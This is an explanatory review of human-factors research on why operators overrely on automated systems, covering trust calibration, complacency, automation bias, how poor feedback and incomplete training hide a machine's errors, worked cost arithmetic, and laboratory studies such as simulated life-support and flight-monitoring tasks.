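# Overreliance on autonomous systems: how mediocre feedback and partial training lead operators to miss cues

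## What overreliance, trust calibration and missed cues mean

Overreliance on automation means depending on an automated system when its performance does not justify doing so. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the problem in cockpits, ships, process plants and cars, and more recently among people who take advice from AI systems. The operator supervises or uses the system and has to step in when it fails. Operators learn how far to trust a system from what it shows them and from the cases they meet in training. If they rarely see its errors, or if their training leaves out some situations that need attention, they may come to trust it more than it deserves, check it less, and miss signs that it has gone wrong.

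### A fault without an alarm

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, put engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within their target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor fails. An automated aid then normally raises a master alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The student carries out those steps and sends a repair order. The student can also check the system directly by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows or a graph of the past four minutes, but each reading disappears after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the student has to do two side tasks, writing down one value every minute and clicking on a connection symbol that appears at unpredictable moments.

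Suppose a student has dealt with nine faults, all of them announced and correctly diagnosed. Then a valve starts to leak and no alarm comes on. The student could see the falling tank level with one click, but nothing on the screen prompts them to check. They write down the value due, click on the connection symbol and wait for an alarm while the cabin drifts out of its safe range.

The student has made an omission error, which means failing to notice or act on a problem because the system gave no alert. This leak is also the first failure, meaning the first error an operator meets after a period of correct operation. If the alarm does come on at a later fault, but the aid gives the wrong cause and the student sends the repair order it recommends, the student makes a commission error, which means following a system's wrong recommendation.

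Two further terms describe the habits behind these errors. Complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation warrants. Automation bias is using a system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. A student who sends a repair order without opening any readings shows both, but either can occur without the other. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a later version of the same task and distinguished three ways a student can come to follow a wrong diagnosis. Some don't open all the readings that would expose it. Others open them without taking in what they show, which the researchers compare to looking but not seeing. A few take in the contradiction and follow the aid anyway. The operator has missed a cue, in the ordinary sense, only in the first two cases.

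Complacency is hard to establish because "less than the situation warrants" requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Each diagnosis has a fixed list of readings that would confirm or refute it, so Bahner and colleagues could score a student from zero (no relevant reading opened) to one (all of them opened). No such list exists for the time between alarms, so there they counted clicks per minute, which can show that one group checks less than another but not that either checks too little. One missed fault doesn't prove complacency either, since an operator who checks at a sensible rate will sometimes be looking at something else. Side jobs also matter, because complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, according to a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The review adds that it occurs in experts as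 well as novices.

### Trust that fits the machine

Researchers usually explain why an operator stops checking in terms of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary is still in use, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, here an automated system, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt a system but leave it unchecked because there is too much else to do. A record of clicks is therefore evidence about reliance, and only indirectly about trust.

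Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the corresponding behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly because of false alarms. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

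Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability by three properties, which the life-support task can illustrate with invented numbers.

- Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can actually do. If the aid's diagnoses are right nine times in ten, a student who expects about one error in ten is well calibrated, and one who expects none is not.
- Resolution is how finely trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a worn sensor cuts the aid's accuracy from 95 to 60 percent. A student whose confidence slips only from "very high" to "high" has poor resolution.
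- Specificity is how far trust is attached to a particular function or situation and not to the system as a whole. A student with high functional specificity can accept the aid's diagnoses and still doubt that its alarm catches every fault. With high temporal specificity, the same student's trust would drop during an hour of bad sensor data and recover afterwards.

Trust that is well calibrated on average can still lack specificity. Suppose an aid's alarm catches 80 percent of faults and its diagnoses are always right. An operator who treats the whole system as 90 percent reliable has the average right, but trusts the alarm too much and the diagnoses too little. The excess trust in the alarm would cause the omission errors, and asking about trust in the system as a whole would not reveal it.

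A trust rating alone also cannot establish overtrust, because calibration is the match between trust and how well a system performs. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) sensibly argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than the most trust possible, and they read the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. Their respondents had watched short videos about facial recognition or biometric payment. Whether complete trust was a mistake would depend on those systems' performance, which a questionnaire does not measure.

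### Reliance and compliance

Operators can trust an alarm both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Joachim Meyer (2004) separated these two responses in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as acting because an alert has come on, and reliance as refraining from action as long as none has. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any dependence on automation. In Meyer's sense, the student who waits while the tank empties is relying, and the one who sends the wrong repair order after an alarm is closer to complying.

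An example shows why compliance and reliance deserve separate names. In 1,000 one-minute periods, 20 contain a fault. The alarm catches 18 of the faults, misses two and goes off falsely ten times. An alarm is then correct in 18 cases out of 28, or 64 percent, and silence is correct in 970 cases out of 972, or 99.8 percent. If the number of false alarms rises to 72, alarms are correct only 20 percent of the time, but the figure for silence remains 99.8 percent. A rational operator would then comply less with alarms but rely just as much on silence.

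If the alarm misses ten faults instead of two, and false alarms return to ten, its silence is still right 99 percent of the time. An operator would therefore find it very hard to tell the bad alarm from the good one just by waiting. Faults are rare enough to cause this difficulty without any psychological effects.

People's compliance and reliance are not as separate as the arithmetic suggests. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an early experiment that pointed to the distinction, students kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Later experimenters have disagreed about how much false alarms also weaken reliance and how much misses also weaken compliance.

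### Feedback from the machine, the world and the trainer

Mediocre feedback is information about a system's state or errors that is sparse, late, ambiguous or easy to overlook. Operators can get feedback from three sources, and its flaws differ by source.

The first cues appear on the machine's own displays. In the life-support task, these are the alarm and the readings, which operators must click to see and which are therefore out of sight if the alarm fails. Parasuraman and Riley list the salience of such indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. It is worse when a display looks normal because the automation is compensating for the fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by working against the change, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. For example, a controller that opens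 a valve further and further to make up for a leak would keep the pressure reading steady. Bainbridge advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Outcome feedback is information about whether a decision was right, received after the decision is made. In the version of the task that Reichenbach and colleagues used, the alarm turns green when a correct repair is complete and stays red after a wrong one. The repair takes a minute, but few real settings give such quick and clear feedback. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, an example in Lee and See, did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Outcomes can also be ambiguous. Bainbridge describes an operator out of practice who takes over a plant and cannot easily tell whether its odd response comes from a fault or from his own clumsy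 control. Some decisions produce no outcome at all, so an operator who skips a check and happens to do no harm cannot tell afterwards whether the check was unnecessary.

The remaining source of feedback is a trainer or supervisor. In the training run by Bahner and colleagues, students who encountered missed alarms had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their detection after each 20-minute unit. The researchers did this to make sure the students noticed the misses, which was sensible because a missed alarm gives no signal. Feedback of this kind becomes mediocre when it arrives long after the session, or when it gives a total without identifying the missed faults. It also covers only the failures the trainer thought to include.

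### Two causal claims

The feedback claim is that poor information about a machine's errors causes overreliance. Operators who get sparse, late, ambiguous or easily overlooked information should trust the machine too much, and should check it less and miss more cues than operators with the same machine and training who get clear, prompt information.

Partial training leaves out some of the situations or failure types in which the operator must pay attention or step in. The claim is that, with the same machine and displays, operators will watch less for a failure their training omitted, and miss it more often, than operators who practised it. This is plausible because trust can be specific to particular functions of a machine. For instance, students who had experienced missed alarms in training later checked more between alarms but verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly.

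Partial training and mediocre feedback are easy to confuse as causes, because operators who encounter a failure in training also learn about the machine's errors. The Berlin experiment varied whether students encountered missed alarms, but not how clearly they learned of them, so it provides evidence about training but little about feedback.

Mediocre feedback or partial training can also cause an operator to miss a cue without any excess of trust. Even a suspicious operator will find a hidden reading hard to notice, and a trainee who has never seen what a leak looks like may open the right graph and fail to recognise the leak. Evidence for overreliance therefore has to include something about trust or checking, not just the missed cue. The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which is a serious objection to placing much hope in training.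 This does not refute the claim about partial training, which concerns what happens when training omits particular failures, but it suggests that even complete training would leave some of the problem in place.

### Where the idea comes from

The concern developed in aviation. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute to Bainbridge that borrows her title, recounts how in 1980 Wiener and Curry traced a series of aircraft accidents to the automation of pilots' tasks. Wiener and Curry also disputed the assumption that automation could eliminate human error.

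Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, extended the argument to process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. She thought people were badly suited to monitoring because, according to vigilance studies, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not effectively monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without practice, and working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback on whether that use was effective.

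Bainbridge proposed training as a partial remedy and acknowledged its limits. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. On this view, all training is partial, though some leaves out more than others. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The paper supports its argument with a few studies and does not test its own claims, but Strauch, a retired accident investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged the problems it described still unresolved 34 years later.

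In 1987, Muir applied the idea of calibration to trust in machines. According to Beltrão and colleagues, she wanted designers to make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive and to help users correct poorly calibrated trust. Parasuraman and Riley discussed misuse alongside disuse in 1997, and in 2004 Lee and See combined this work with research on trust between people.

### Kinds of evidence

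A theorist can explain how invisible errors might lead to less checking and predict what would follow, but only observation can show how often it happens. Laboratory experiments are best at isolating a cause, because the experimenter decides who gets which training or display, but their conditions are artificial. The Berlin students were new to the task and met 14 faults in 100 minutes, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working life-support system. Driving simulators and test tracks are closer to a real task, though the drivers know they are in a study. In experiments with AI advisers, researchers can establish the right answer beforehand and count how often people accept a wrong one, but they often test single judgments rather than long periods of monitoring.

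Surveys, such as Wiener's survey of airline captains, record what operators believe and are willing to report. Researchers who observe operators at work or on the road can record behaviour, but they seldom control what the operators learned beforehand. Accident investigators can often reconstruct in detail which cues were available and what the crew did about them. But they investigate only when something has gone wrong, so they learn little about the many voyages on which a crew checked just as rarely and arrived safely.

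## Theory: how experience without visible errors lowers checking

A crew that checks rarely and arrives safely has some reason to think more checking was unnecessary. The main theories of overreliance start from this inference. It is often sound, because a reliable machine needs little checking, but the crew would infer the same thing if the machine had made errors that nobody noticed.

In the life-support task, a student who receives several correct diagnoses would come to trust the aid. They would then open fewer of the readings that could confirm each diagnosis, which would leave more time for the side tasks but also let more of the aid's errors go unnoticed. They would take the lack of known errors as further evidence that the aid is reliable, trust it more, and check even less. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop of this kind. Operators may monitor highly trusted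 automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even while occasional faults occur.

Some of these steps have better support than others. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation on a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee (1992) found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Less checking leads to fewer known errors only where some errors stay hidden unless someone looks for them, which is why the quality of feedback matters. If every wrong repair order sets off an alarm, for example, a student who never checks still learns of every error afterwards.

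### Two opposing loops

Reichenbach and colleagues add a second loop that works against the first. Their positive loop starts when the operator finds the aid's advice correct. As this happens repeatedly, trust rises and the operator eventually puts less effort into cross-checking. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort reinforces the habit. The negative loop starts when the operator experiences a failure, which lowers trust and increases checking. Even a single failure can reduce trust considerably, and in their experiment failures had a stronger effect than correct diagnoses.

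The negative loop works only when the operator notices a failure. If a student accepts a wrong diagnosis and sees no harm from it, they count it as another correct diagnosis, and their trust rises a little instead of falling. Mediocre feedback therefore weakens this corrective loop and strengthens the one that misleads the operator.

Reliability has a similar effect, since a machine that seldom fails gives its operator few failures to notice. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, calls this the "automation conundrum": the more reliable and robust the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. An operator who checks a more reliable machine less may be right to do so, even though they will react more slowly when it fails, so this is not always overreliance in the sense used here. To distinguish overreliance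 from a justified reduction in checking, we need a way to judge how much checking is worth the effort.

### When hidden errors make checking look wasteful

As an invented example, suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, a true error rate of 5 percent. Feedback reveals 40 percent of the errors, so the operator learns of 20 and sees an error rate of 2 percent. Checking an output takes one unit of effort and always catches any error. A missed error causes harm equivalent to 30 units of effort, whether or not the operator hears of it.

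If the chance of an error is *p*, leaving an output unchecked loses 30*p* units on average, and checking it uses 1 unit. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 1/30, or about 3.3 percent. The operator should check at the true error rate of 5 percent, but not at the 2 percent rate they have experienced. Over 1,000 outputs, an operator who stops checking expects to lose 600 units to missed errors instead of using 1,000 on checks, but actually loses 1,500 on average.

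Feedback that reveals only 40 percent of errors misleads the operator only when the true error rate is between 3.3 and 8.3 percent. If the true rate is lower, the operator is right to skip the check. If it is higher, the visible errors are enough to put the experienced rate over the threshold. With a true rate of 5 percent, feedback that revealed just over two-thirds of the errors would keep the operator checking. If the theory is right, experimenters should find that hidden errors have little effect when machines are very good or very bad for the stakes involved.

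So far the 40 percent has been fixed, but operators also find errors by checking. Suppose the operator checks a random share *c* of the outputs. They learn of every error among those, and of 40 percent of the errors among the rest:

experienced error rate = 5% × (*c* + 0.4 × (1 − *c*)) = 2% + 3% × *c*

This passes 3.3 percent when *c* is about 44 percent. An operator who checks more than that sees enough errors to justify checking everything, while one who checks less sees so few that checking looks wasteful, and sees even fewer as they cut back. Two people with the same machine could thus settle into opposite habits, each supported by their own experience. Lee and See describe something similar for the choice between automatic and manual control, where a small difference in initial trust may lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand, which then widens the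 difference in their trust.

The arithmetic assumes that the operator treats an output with no known error as correct. An operator who knew that only 40 percent of errors come to light could divide the observed 2 percent by 0.4 to get the true rate of 5 percent. An operator who counted errors only among the outputs they had checked would also get about 5 percent, even from checking one in ten, as long as they chose those at random. Hidden errors therefore cause overreliance only if the operator fails to allow for them, and the feedback claim depends on whether people do fail in this way.

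The threshold also leaves out what the operator learns about the machine by checking. Lee and See mention operators who deliberately sacrifice some performance to find out how a system behaves. An operator who expects to use a machine for years would benefit from continuing to check a few outputs, even if the errors they know of put its error rate at 2 percent.

### Trust that lags behind the machine

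Trust also takes time to change. In the pasteurisation plant, operators could use automatic controllers or take over by hand, and Lee asked them to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Faults affected trust over several trials. Drawing on Lee's work with Moray, Lee and See report that trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered. After a permanent fault, it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

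A first-order differential equation can account for these changes. In its simplest form it is

d*T*/d*t* = (*T*\* − *T*) / τ

where *T* is the operator's trust, *T*\* is the level at which trust would settle given what the operator now sees, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly trust moves. The operator closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each period, so trust changes most at first and then more and more slowly.

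Suppose a controller deteriorates so that the right level of trust drops from 9 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and on each trial the operator closes a fifth of the remaining gap between their trust and the right level. Trust falls to 8 after one trial and 7.2 after two, and is still 5.6 after five. Lee and See call this slowness inertia. An operator with a long time constant has low temporal specificity and will trust a failing machine too much for a while, even if every error is visible.

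Hidden errors cause a more lasting problem than inertia. Inertia slows operators down, but with enough trials they still reach the right level of trust. If some errors are never noticed, *T*\* is too high, and more experience brings operators closer to the wrong level. An experimenter who follows people for a single short session could easily mistake one problem for the other.

Distrust can also sustain itself. Lee and See point out that operators can watch some automation, such as an automatic pump controller, only while they are using it. Once they switch to manual control, they get little new evidence about it, which may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover when a machine improves.

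### Training that leaves out the bad cases

In the examples so far, the machine was equally likely to err on any output. Real machines usually err more in some situations than in others, and training may not cover every situation.

Suppose an operator's work consists of ten equally common situations. In nine of them the machine errs 1 percent of the time, and in the tenth it errs 40 percent of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9 percent. Training covers only the nine low-error situations, so a trainee sees an average of one failure in 100 cases.

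If the trainee began by thinking every error rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely (a uniform prior), the standard Bayesian estimate is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. This gives 2/102, or about 2 percent. With the same costs as before, the trainee decides not to check. They reasoned correctly from the cases they saw, and nobody hid an error from them, but the estimate is too low for the job because those cases were not typical of it.

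Suppose the trainer now tells them the true average, 4.9 percent. This is above the threshold, so they check everything, which is a small improvement. The costs over 1,000 outputs are as follows.

| What the operator checks | Checks | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 49 | 1,470 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only the tenth situation | 100 | 9 | 370 |

An operator who knows only the machine's average accuracy trusts it equally when it is right 99 percent of the time and when it is right 60 percent of the time. This trust is well calibrated overall, but its resolution is poor, and correcting the operator's estimate of the average will not improve that resolution. Knowing the average saves 470 units, while knowing which situation is bad saves 1,100.

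The operator might still learn about the tenth situation on the job. If feedback reveals 40 percent of the errors there, they would see an error rate of 16 percent, far above the threshold. But they would have to notice that the errors come from the same situation. If they count all their work together, they see 40 percent of the overall 4.9 percent error rate, which is again about 2 percent, so the training seems right. A trainer could help just by naming the situation. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, suggests that before operators use a system, they learn how it could fail and under what conditions, for instance that a self-driving car's sensor can't pick out low contrast in poor visibility.

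Trainees may never see a rare failure, even if training leaves nothing out on purpose. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, a trainee who sees 100 cases has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of seeing no failure. The trainee would need to see around 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Wickens uses the term "black swan" for such a failure, which occurs in 0.1 percent of cases across the population of users and which the typical user never sees.

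A trainee who sees 100 correct cases and applies the same Bayesian rule would estimate an error rate of 1/102, or about 1 percent. That is ten times too high, so the trainee would not overtrust the machine. Overtrust arises when the trainee instead concludes from the correct cases that the machine never fails. This would do no harm if a missed error meant a loss of 30 units, because checking isn't worthwhile at the true error rate of 0.1 percent. If the loss were 5,000 units, as it might be in a cockpit, checking would be worthwhile at any rate above 0.02 percent, and assuming that the machine never fails would be a serious mistake.

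Telling trainees the machine's failure rate may not solve the problem either. Wickens argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from description, and recommends having trainees experience a failure during training, before they encounter one on the job. This would leave them with an exaggerated idea of how often the machine fails, but that may be acceptable when missing an error would have very serious consequences.

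### Dropping a check without deciding to

Both worked examples treat checking as a calculated choice. They help show when less checking is a mistake, but they probably don't describe how operators decide, since hardly any operators know how much time or effort a check takes or use such a figure in a calculation.

*Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks* (Lüdtke, Osterloh et al., 2010) summarises the theory of learned carelessness, which the German psychologists Frey and Schulz-Hardt published in 1997. According to the theory, people tend to neglect a safety precaution if this has an immediate advantage, such as saving time. They first follow the precaution several times and find that no hazard occurs. Then they start leaving it out, and each time nothing bad happens they become more likely to leave it out again. This can happen without any increase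 in trust, so a pilot who skips a check may think no better of the autopilot than before.

Lüdtke and colleagues built this process into a simulated pilot. To change the route, the pilot sends a new flight plan to air traffic control, receives a reply, checks whether the controller has altered the altitude, and presses a button to activate the route. The program stores this procedure as if-then rules. One rule has the pilot look at the display for altitude changes, and the next stores the result in memory. The controller hardly ever changes the altitude at this stage, so the result is nearly always "no changes". A learning algorithm merges the two rules to save effort, and the simulated pilot then records "no changes" without looking at the display.

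In the simulation, the pilot acquired this shortcut after ten repetitions and used it on the eleventh. On a later simulated flight, a fuel pump failed, limiting the aircraft to 10,000 feet. The controller then sent a shorter route with an altitude of 11,000 feet. The simulated pilot activated it without checking, and noticed only when routine monitoring showed that the aircraft was climbing. When the researchers added a thunderstorm to watch, the pilot took considerably longer to notice. In another version, the pump failure switched the simulated pilot to deliberate processing, so it kept the check and caught the wrong altitude.

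These results come from a simulation, which the researchers had not yet compared with the behaviour of real pilots. The figure of ten repetitions comes from their algorithm and does not indicate how soon a person would drop a check. The simulation does show that the theory is precise enough to run as a program, and that a person could lose a check by becoming efficient at a procedure. Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, had already applied the idea to a Piper Cheyenne autopilot at the Lufthansa Flight Training Centre. They let the model degrade the correct procedure, then searched exhaustively for the errors that a pilot with the degraded procedure could make.

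If operators skip a check because they trust the machine too much, accurate information about its errors should bring the check back. That information may not help when they skip it out of habit, because they may agree that the machine errs 5 percent of the time and still press the button without checking.

### Where attention comes in

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, proposes an integrated model of complacency and automation bias that centers on attention. It concludes that both depend on similar attentional processes and result from an interaction between the characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation. Researchers had usually treated complacency as a monitoring problem and automation bias as a decision-making problem.

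In the life-support example, the student's attitude to computers is a personal characteristic, the side tasks are part of the situation, and the aid's reliability is a property of the automation. On a quiet shift, the student might check every diagnosis. With the same trust in the aid, the student might check none when a value is due for recording and the connection symbol has just appeared. This difference would be hard to explain by trust alone.

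Side tasks that compete for attention also raise the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. If they double the effort of a check, the threshold rises to 6.7 percent, and an operator who knows that the error rate is 5 percent has good reason not to check. The threshold also rises to 6.7 percent if a check takes no extra effort but a distracted operator opens the right readings and notices only half of the errors they show. So a busy operator may miss errors without misjudging the machine, and whether we should call this complacency depends on whether the side tasks deserved the attention they got.

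The reviewers also found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. This fits the positive loop, because practice with a machine that nearly always works gives the operator more of the experience that lowered their checking.

If attention is as important as Parasuraman and Manzey think, better feedback will help less than the worked example suggests. It could correct operators' idea of the error rate, but they would still have too much to do. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary feedback and workload independently, and measure what operators believe about the machine as well as what they check.

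### Whether trust drives the behaviour

The loop also works only if trust changes what operators do. Wickens warns that the correlation between trust and dependence on automation is positive but often low. People may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, or use automation they don't trust because the company requires it. He concludes that researchers should not use trust, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for dependence.

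Lee's results seem to offer more support for trust as an explanation. His statistical model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in how much operators used three automatic controllers. But the model combined trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control and with individual biases, so these figures don't measure the effect of trust alone. The model also predicted whether operators used the automation, not how carefully they watched it. The finding that operators monitored untrusted automation more often is more directly relevant to the loop, though something else, such as a recent fault, may have both lowered their trust and drawn their attention.

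Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are different. A typical experimenter makes an AI system more or less trustworthy, counts how often people follow its advice, and treats the count as evidence about trust. If the same count is used to measure both trust and reliance, it cannot show that one causes the other. Such a study could show that people followed bad advice, but not that they did so because they trusted the system too much.

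Some studies avoid this objection by measuring trust separately from behavior. Lee asked operators to rate their trust and recorded which controllers they used. Reichenbach and colleagues asked students to rate the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale and counted the readings they opened. Studies like these can test whether trust and checking change together, and can provide evidence against the theory if they don't.

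Overreliance can also be defined without mentioning trust. In the worked examples, an operator relies too much if they skip a check when the true error rate is above the threshold, whatever they feel about the machine. Benk and Sokol discuss a similar 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues, which uses statistical decision theory. It assumes known costs and benefits and compares people with an ideal decision maker. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only for small-world problems, where someone can list the possible states and outcomes and say which answers are correct. In a large-world problem, people know their goals and options only in part, and the advice may change what they want.

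Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is hurt. Measuring the tool's error rate requires first deciding what question it should have answered.

This limits the theory more in some cases than in others. Detecting a leaking valve is a small-world problem, and detecting a wrong altitude mostly is too. In both cases, an experimenter can count the errors, roughly estimate the harm from missing one, and work out whether an operator checked enough. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may well depend on it too much, but no one has a true error rate to compare with their trust, and the threshold for checking has no clear value.

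## Laboratory experiments on monitoring: cues not looked at and cues looked at but not noticed

An experimenter can plant an error, such as a leaking valve or a wrong diagnosis, and count who catches it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have done this to find out whether people with an automated aid miss errors they would otherwise have caught, and whether they miss them because they didn't look.

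### Faults that the aid does not announce

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people run a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, participants detected 33 percent of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

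This fits the idea that steady experience leads to a settled expectation, and that a machine whose errors come in bursts gives people a reason to keep looking. But attention was at least as important. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks and left only monitoring, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was or whether its reliability changed. If the machine's record lowered detection simply by making people trust it, it should have done so even when they had nothing else to do.

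Neither experiment shows how people would have done without automation. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes a comparison that she also published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. The gauge stayed there for ten seconds if they didn't respond. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the map and gauges were always right.

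The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. The published statistics imply that this comparison included only 64 of the 80 students, and the report gives no reason. The difference between the groups is large enough that the missing students probably don't account for it.

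Overall, however, students with the aid responded correctly to more events, 89 of 100 against 84 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid's advice was right, they responded correctly to 83, against 72 for students without it. So if every event matters equally, depending on this aid was better than having none, even though it caused errors that unaided students almost never made.

The students missed two in five of the events that the aid failed to announce, but these misses are hard to attribute to excessive trust, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. When the experimenter asked them afterwards, they estimated on average that it had announced 81 percent of events. The true figure was 94 percent.

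Differences between students give the theory a little more support. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. Skitka at one point describes this pattern in reverse, as if the students who found the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but the signs of the correlations contradict this. The correlations also don't show that doubt made students more careful, because a student who caught more of the aid's errors would also know of more errors to report.

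### How often an ideal monitor would look

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to this whole line of evidence. They argued that even an ideal monitor will miss some signals while looking elsewhere, so detection rates alone cannot show that an operator was complacent. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and then show that the operator looked less often.

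In Skitka's gauge-monitoring task, a student without the aid had to notice and respond to an event about every 40 seconds. For a student with the aid, an unannounced event came up only about every 11 minutes, so it made sense to look less often. If a gauge stays in the red zone for ten seconds, someone who glances at it every ten seconds will always catch it, and someone who glances every 17 seconds will catch it 59 percent of the time. Aided students noticed the six unannounced events at the same rate. They also had a joystick task that could not wait, so 17 seconds between glances may not have been too long.

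The tracking results count against this defence. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the target, their tracking should have improved, but it showed no measurable improvement. They may have checked the gauges less and gained little from it. This is weak evidence, since nobody recorded where the students looked and a small improvement could have gone undetected.

Later experimenters answered the objection with the life-support task, where each diagnosis has a fixed list of readings to check. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguished the readings an operator must open to confirm a diagnosis beyond doubt from others that were only relevant. Confirming the simplest faults took two readings, and others took three or four. The hardest took two readings and two trial interventions, because two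 different faults produced the same readings until the operator intervened.

In the first of their two experiments, 42 engineering students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row. Over time, the students opened fewer of the relevant readings, but the share of necessary readings they opened stayed at about 93.5 percent. They had mostly learned which readings they could skip, though a researcher who counted only clicks might well have called the decline complacency.

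The students completed 97.6 percent of the necessary checking steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest, which took more effort to check. Most of the missed steps on the hardest faults came from a group whose aid carried out the repair as well as naming the fault. These students generally opened the readings but skipped the trial interventions.

The score measures how far students fell short of a complete check. The experimenters had warned them to check each diagnosis before sending a repair order, so the score shows that they did less than instructed. The experiment did not include the trade-offs that determine whether a complete check would be worth the effort in a real control room, with an aid that is nearly always right and other work waiting.

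### Wrong advice and missing advice

Skitka's aid also gave six wrong directives, which the gauges or the map plainly contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. These numbers have no direct comparison, because a student without the aid has no directives to follow.

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it sent the repair order it recommended. Another 14 students had worked without an aid from the start, and 13 of them diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was well within the students' ability, so the wrong advice must have led many of them away from an answer they could have found.

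An aid can also fail by offering no advice. Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared this failure with wrong advice in another process control simulation. Participants first had several trials in which the aid was right. Then, without warning, one group got a wrong diagnosis and another got none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

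A likely reason is that a missing diagnosis is itself a cue. The operator sees an unexplained problem and starts to work it out. A wrong diagnosis gives no such cue because it looks just like a right one. The same reasoning suggests that missing advice would be more harmful where the operator has no other sign of a problem, as with the six events that Skitka's aid left out.

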